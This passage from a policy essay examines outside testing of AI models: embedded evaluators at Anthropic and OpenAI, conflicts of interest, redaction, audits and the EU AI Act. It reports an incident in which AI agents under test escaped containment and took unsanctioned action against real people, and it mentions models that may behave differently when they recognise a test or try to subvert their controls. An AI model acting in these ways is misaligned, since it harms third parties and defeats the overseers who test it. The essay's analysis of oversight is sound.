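They found that mistake by going back to OpenAI. After their first private report they asked how OpenAI had assembled the data, and after the second, which pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a fuller set. The published report lists its remaining limits at length. These steps are a good answer to the charge of haste, and a standing arrangement should make such follow-up easier because the evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate each return visit. But it can't make a quick result apply more widely. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little outside the specific settings in which researchers obtained them. Astra's 29.2 percent is a rate for one set of simulations, so readers shouldn't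 treat it as a forecast.

### Can the testers keep the models contained?

Permanent access to powerful models creates a security problem. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters to learn what they could do under permissive conditions.

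An evaluator that keeps one secure system can improve it after such an incident, while a team that builds a new system for every study may repeat old mistakes. On 1 October, AISI published an account of its security changes and acknowledged that more work remained. However, sealing a test tightly makes it less like the conditions in which an attacker would use the model.

The danger is smaller for most biological uplift trials, in which a person asks a chatbot questions and the chatbot cannot attack anyone's computer. The main worry is a leak of hazardous answers or of the login to a version without safeguards. RAND's protected network and custom chat window in 2023 were a reasonable precaution against both, and RAND could have kept them running for the next model.

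### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works within an AI company and has access to unreleased models, internal records and some of the staff. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day and promised "employee-like access".

The case for embedding evaluators is partly about timing. Marius Hobbhahn warns that a model could do harm before release, which is also a reason for outside testing during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outside testers can't see, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

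Only the last of these has much to do with biological uplift, but tests during training would also give a think tank more time to prepare. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training goes on. If a checkpoint already scored above the mark that triggers a human trial, the think tank could start recruiting weeks or months before release. It should then run the trial on the finished model or say that it tested an earlier one.

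Anthropic moved first, on 18 September, when its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and acknowledged that many details were still open. By 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had begun to receive employee-like access and Anthropic was also working with SecureBio. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do.

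| Company | Evaluator | Work | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) | Red teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests | Partnership announced in September |
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Access had begun by 15 October |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | No detailed scope announced | Already working with Anthropic in October |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, starting in early December |
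| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Six people for four months, announced in November |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Agreement announced in November |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Agreement announced in November |

None of the six evaluators is a think tank or an FFRDC, and only SecureBio specialises in biology. OpenAI's four mostly study whether a model behaves as intended, rather than how much it would help someone who means harm. Transluce can't finish before mid-January 2027 and Apollo can't finish before spring, so in December it was too early to judge either pilot by its results.

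OpenAI's critics objected to the terms it set for outside assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

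The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concluded the same about the whole programme, though he praised the choice of partners. But internal messages matter much less for a study like RAND's than for an investigation of the company. A think tank measuring uplift needs a stable version of the model both with and without safeguards, access for many participants at once, and permission to publish. None of OpenAI's announced pilots is set up to provide all of these.

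### Money and dependence

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice to evaluate Anthropic, however competent its staff are.

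METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, but they do accept free computing. METR used about $400,000 of it in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They wrote that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Evaluators who take no fee still face this problem, because the company can deny them access next time.

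People inside the company may feel similar pressure. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on conversations with staff will learn less if staff are afraid to talk.

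The cost of testing is a serious obstacle for outsiders but a minor one for developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. A human trial at the $2 million assumed earlier would cost 1 percent of one partner's yearly share. A nonprofit would have to raise the same sum from donors. Some cyber tests also cost more than they appear to. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that to build a harder benchmark, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at up to $100,000 each, competing with hostile governments for them.

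If several developers paid into a fund and someone else chose the evaluators, a think tank could receive developers' money without depending on any one company's goodwill for its next grant. It would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

### Who decides what the public learns?

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to a competitor. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its talks, and that evaluators it had worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major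 redactions.

Under Anthropic's distinction, a think tank that had never worked with the company would presumably start as a new evaluator and need approval for its report. Few research organisations with a reputation to protect should accept that condition. Reuters also described a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That might protect secrets, but it would prevent the same team from comparing several companies' new models, which is among the most useful things a think tank can do.

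Early access may not lead to an early public result, as Transluce's terms show. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish findings about such models. OpenAI can also request redactions to Transluce's other findings. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. Other readers may not learn what was removed, but Transluce is allowed to say publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

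The companies have a reasonable argument for some secrecy. On 5 November, METR published a separate review of Anthropic, estimating that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the review drew on about 11 weeks of internal data, running to late October, so METR published within weeks of receiving the last of it. Anthropic removed a lot from the text. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster.

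His argument is strongest for training methods. It gives a company little reason to hide a model's version, the dates of a test, the number of participants or the margin of error, and readers need all four to judge a result. Before anyone knows whether the result will be embarrassing, a standing agreement should bar the company from redacting them. Hazardous biological details may need to be redacted, and an outside expert could decide that more credibly than the developer.

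### Audits and legal powers

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 committed six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of that commitment. But the accord is voluntary and the companies choose their own auditors, so it does little to reduce evaluators' dependence on them.

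Laws can do more, and Illinois has made external audits a legal duty for AI developers. How much such a duty helps outside testers depends on whether it includes access to the model. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its safety plan won't find out whether the model helps novices do laboratory work.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access, including to source code, and fine a company that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

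That last provision could give a think tank access even if the developer is unwilling to grant it. But it is for investigating a particular concern and doesn't reserve a testing period for every new model. The Commission could use it much faster if it chose its experts, checked them for conflicts of interest and approved their protocols before it had a case. The same preparation would help with an incident like the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings.

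### A recheck date on every report

An easier reform requires no access agreement. Every report could state its test dates and exact model versions at the front, and name a date or event after which someone should recheck its findings.

If RAND had scheduled a recheck of its 2024 report for six months after publication, it would have been due on 25 July 2024, 13 days before Representative Lofgren's letter on the California bill. She might not have seen that date, since she cited a paper that cited RAND. Later papers are more likely to repeat a test date along with the finding if it appears in the original report's title or in the sentence that people quote.

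A fixed date for rechecking a result is easy to understand, but models improve unevenly. For a null result, a better trigger would be a new model that beats the tested ones by a set margin on a related benchmark, or a change that loosens the tested model's safeguards. The date can serve as a backstop if neither happens. If a study finds that a model clearly can help with a task, the result needs rechecking less often, mainly to see whether the public can still get that help.

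A researcher could recheck a study without repeating it by running an existing benchmark on the newest models, which takes about a week, and adding a dated note that their scores are much higher and that nobody has repeated the human trial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log that works roughly like this. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. But the log records corrections to a document about one model, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to review anything by a given date.

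Some readers would misuse the labels: they might treat a report as current until its date arrives, even if a much stronger model had come out the week before, or treat an overdue report as refuted. "Recheck after" is therefore better wording than "valid until". Think tanks would also have to set aside a little money for the recheck when a project starts, because the researchers may have moved on by the time it is due.

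Anonymous models are a bigger problem. RAND's 2024 report didn't name the models it tested, so nobody outside RAND could have told when one of these events made a recheck due. If a think tank has a good reason to hide the names, it has to do the recheck itself.
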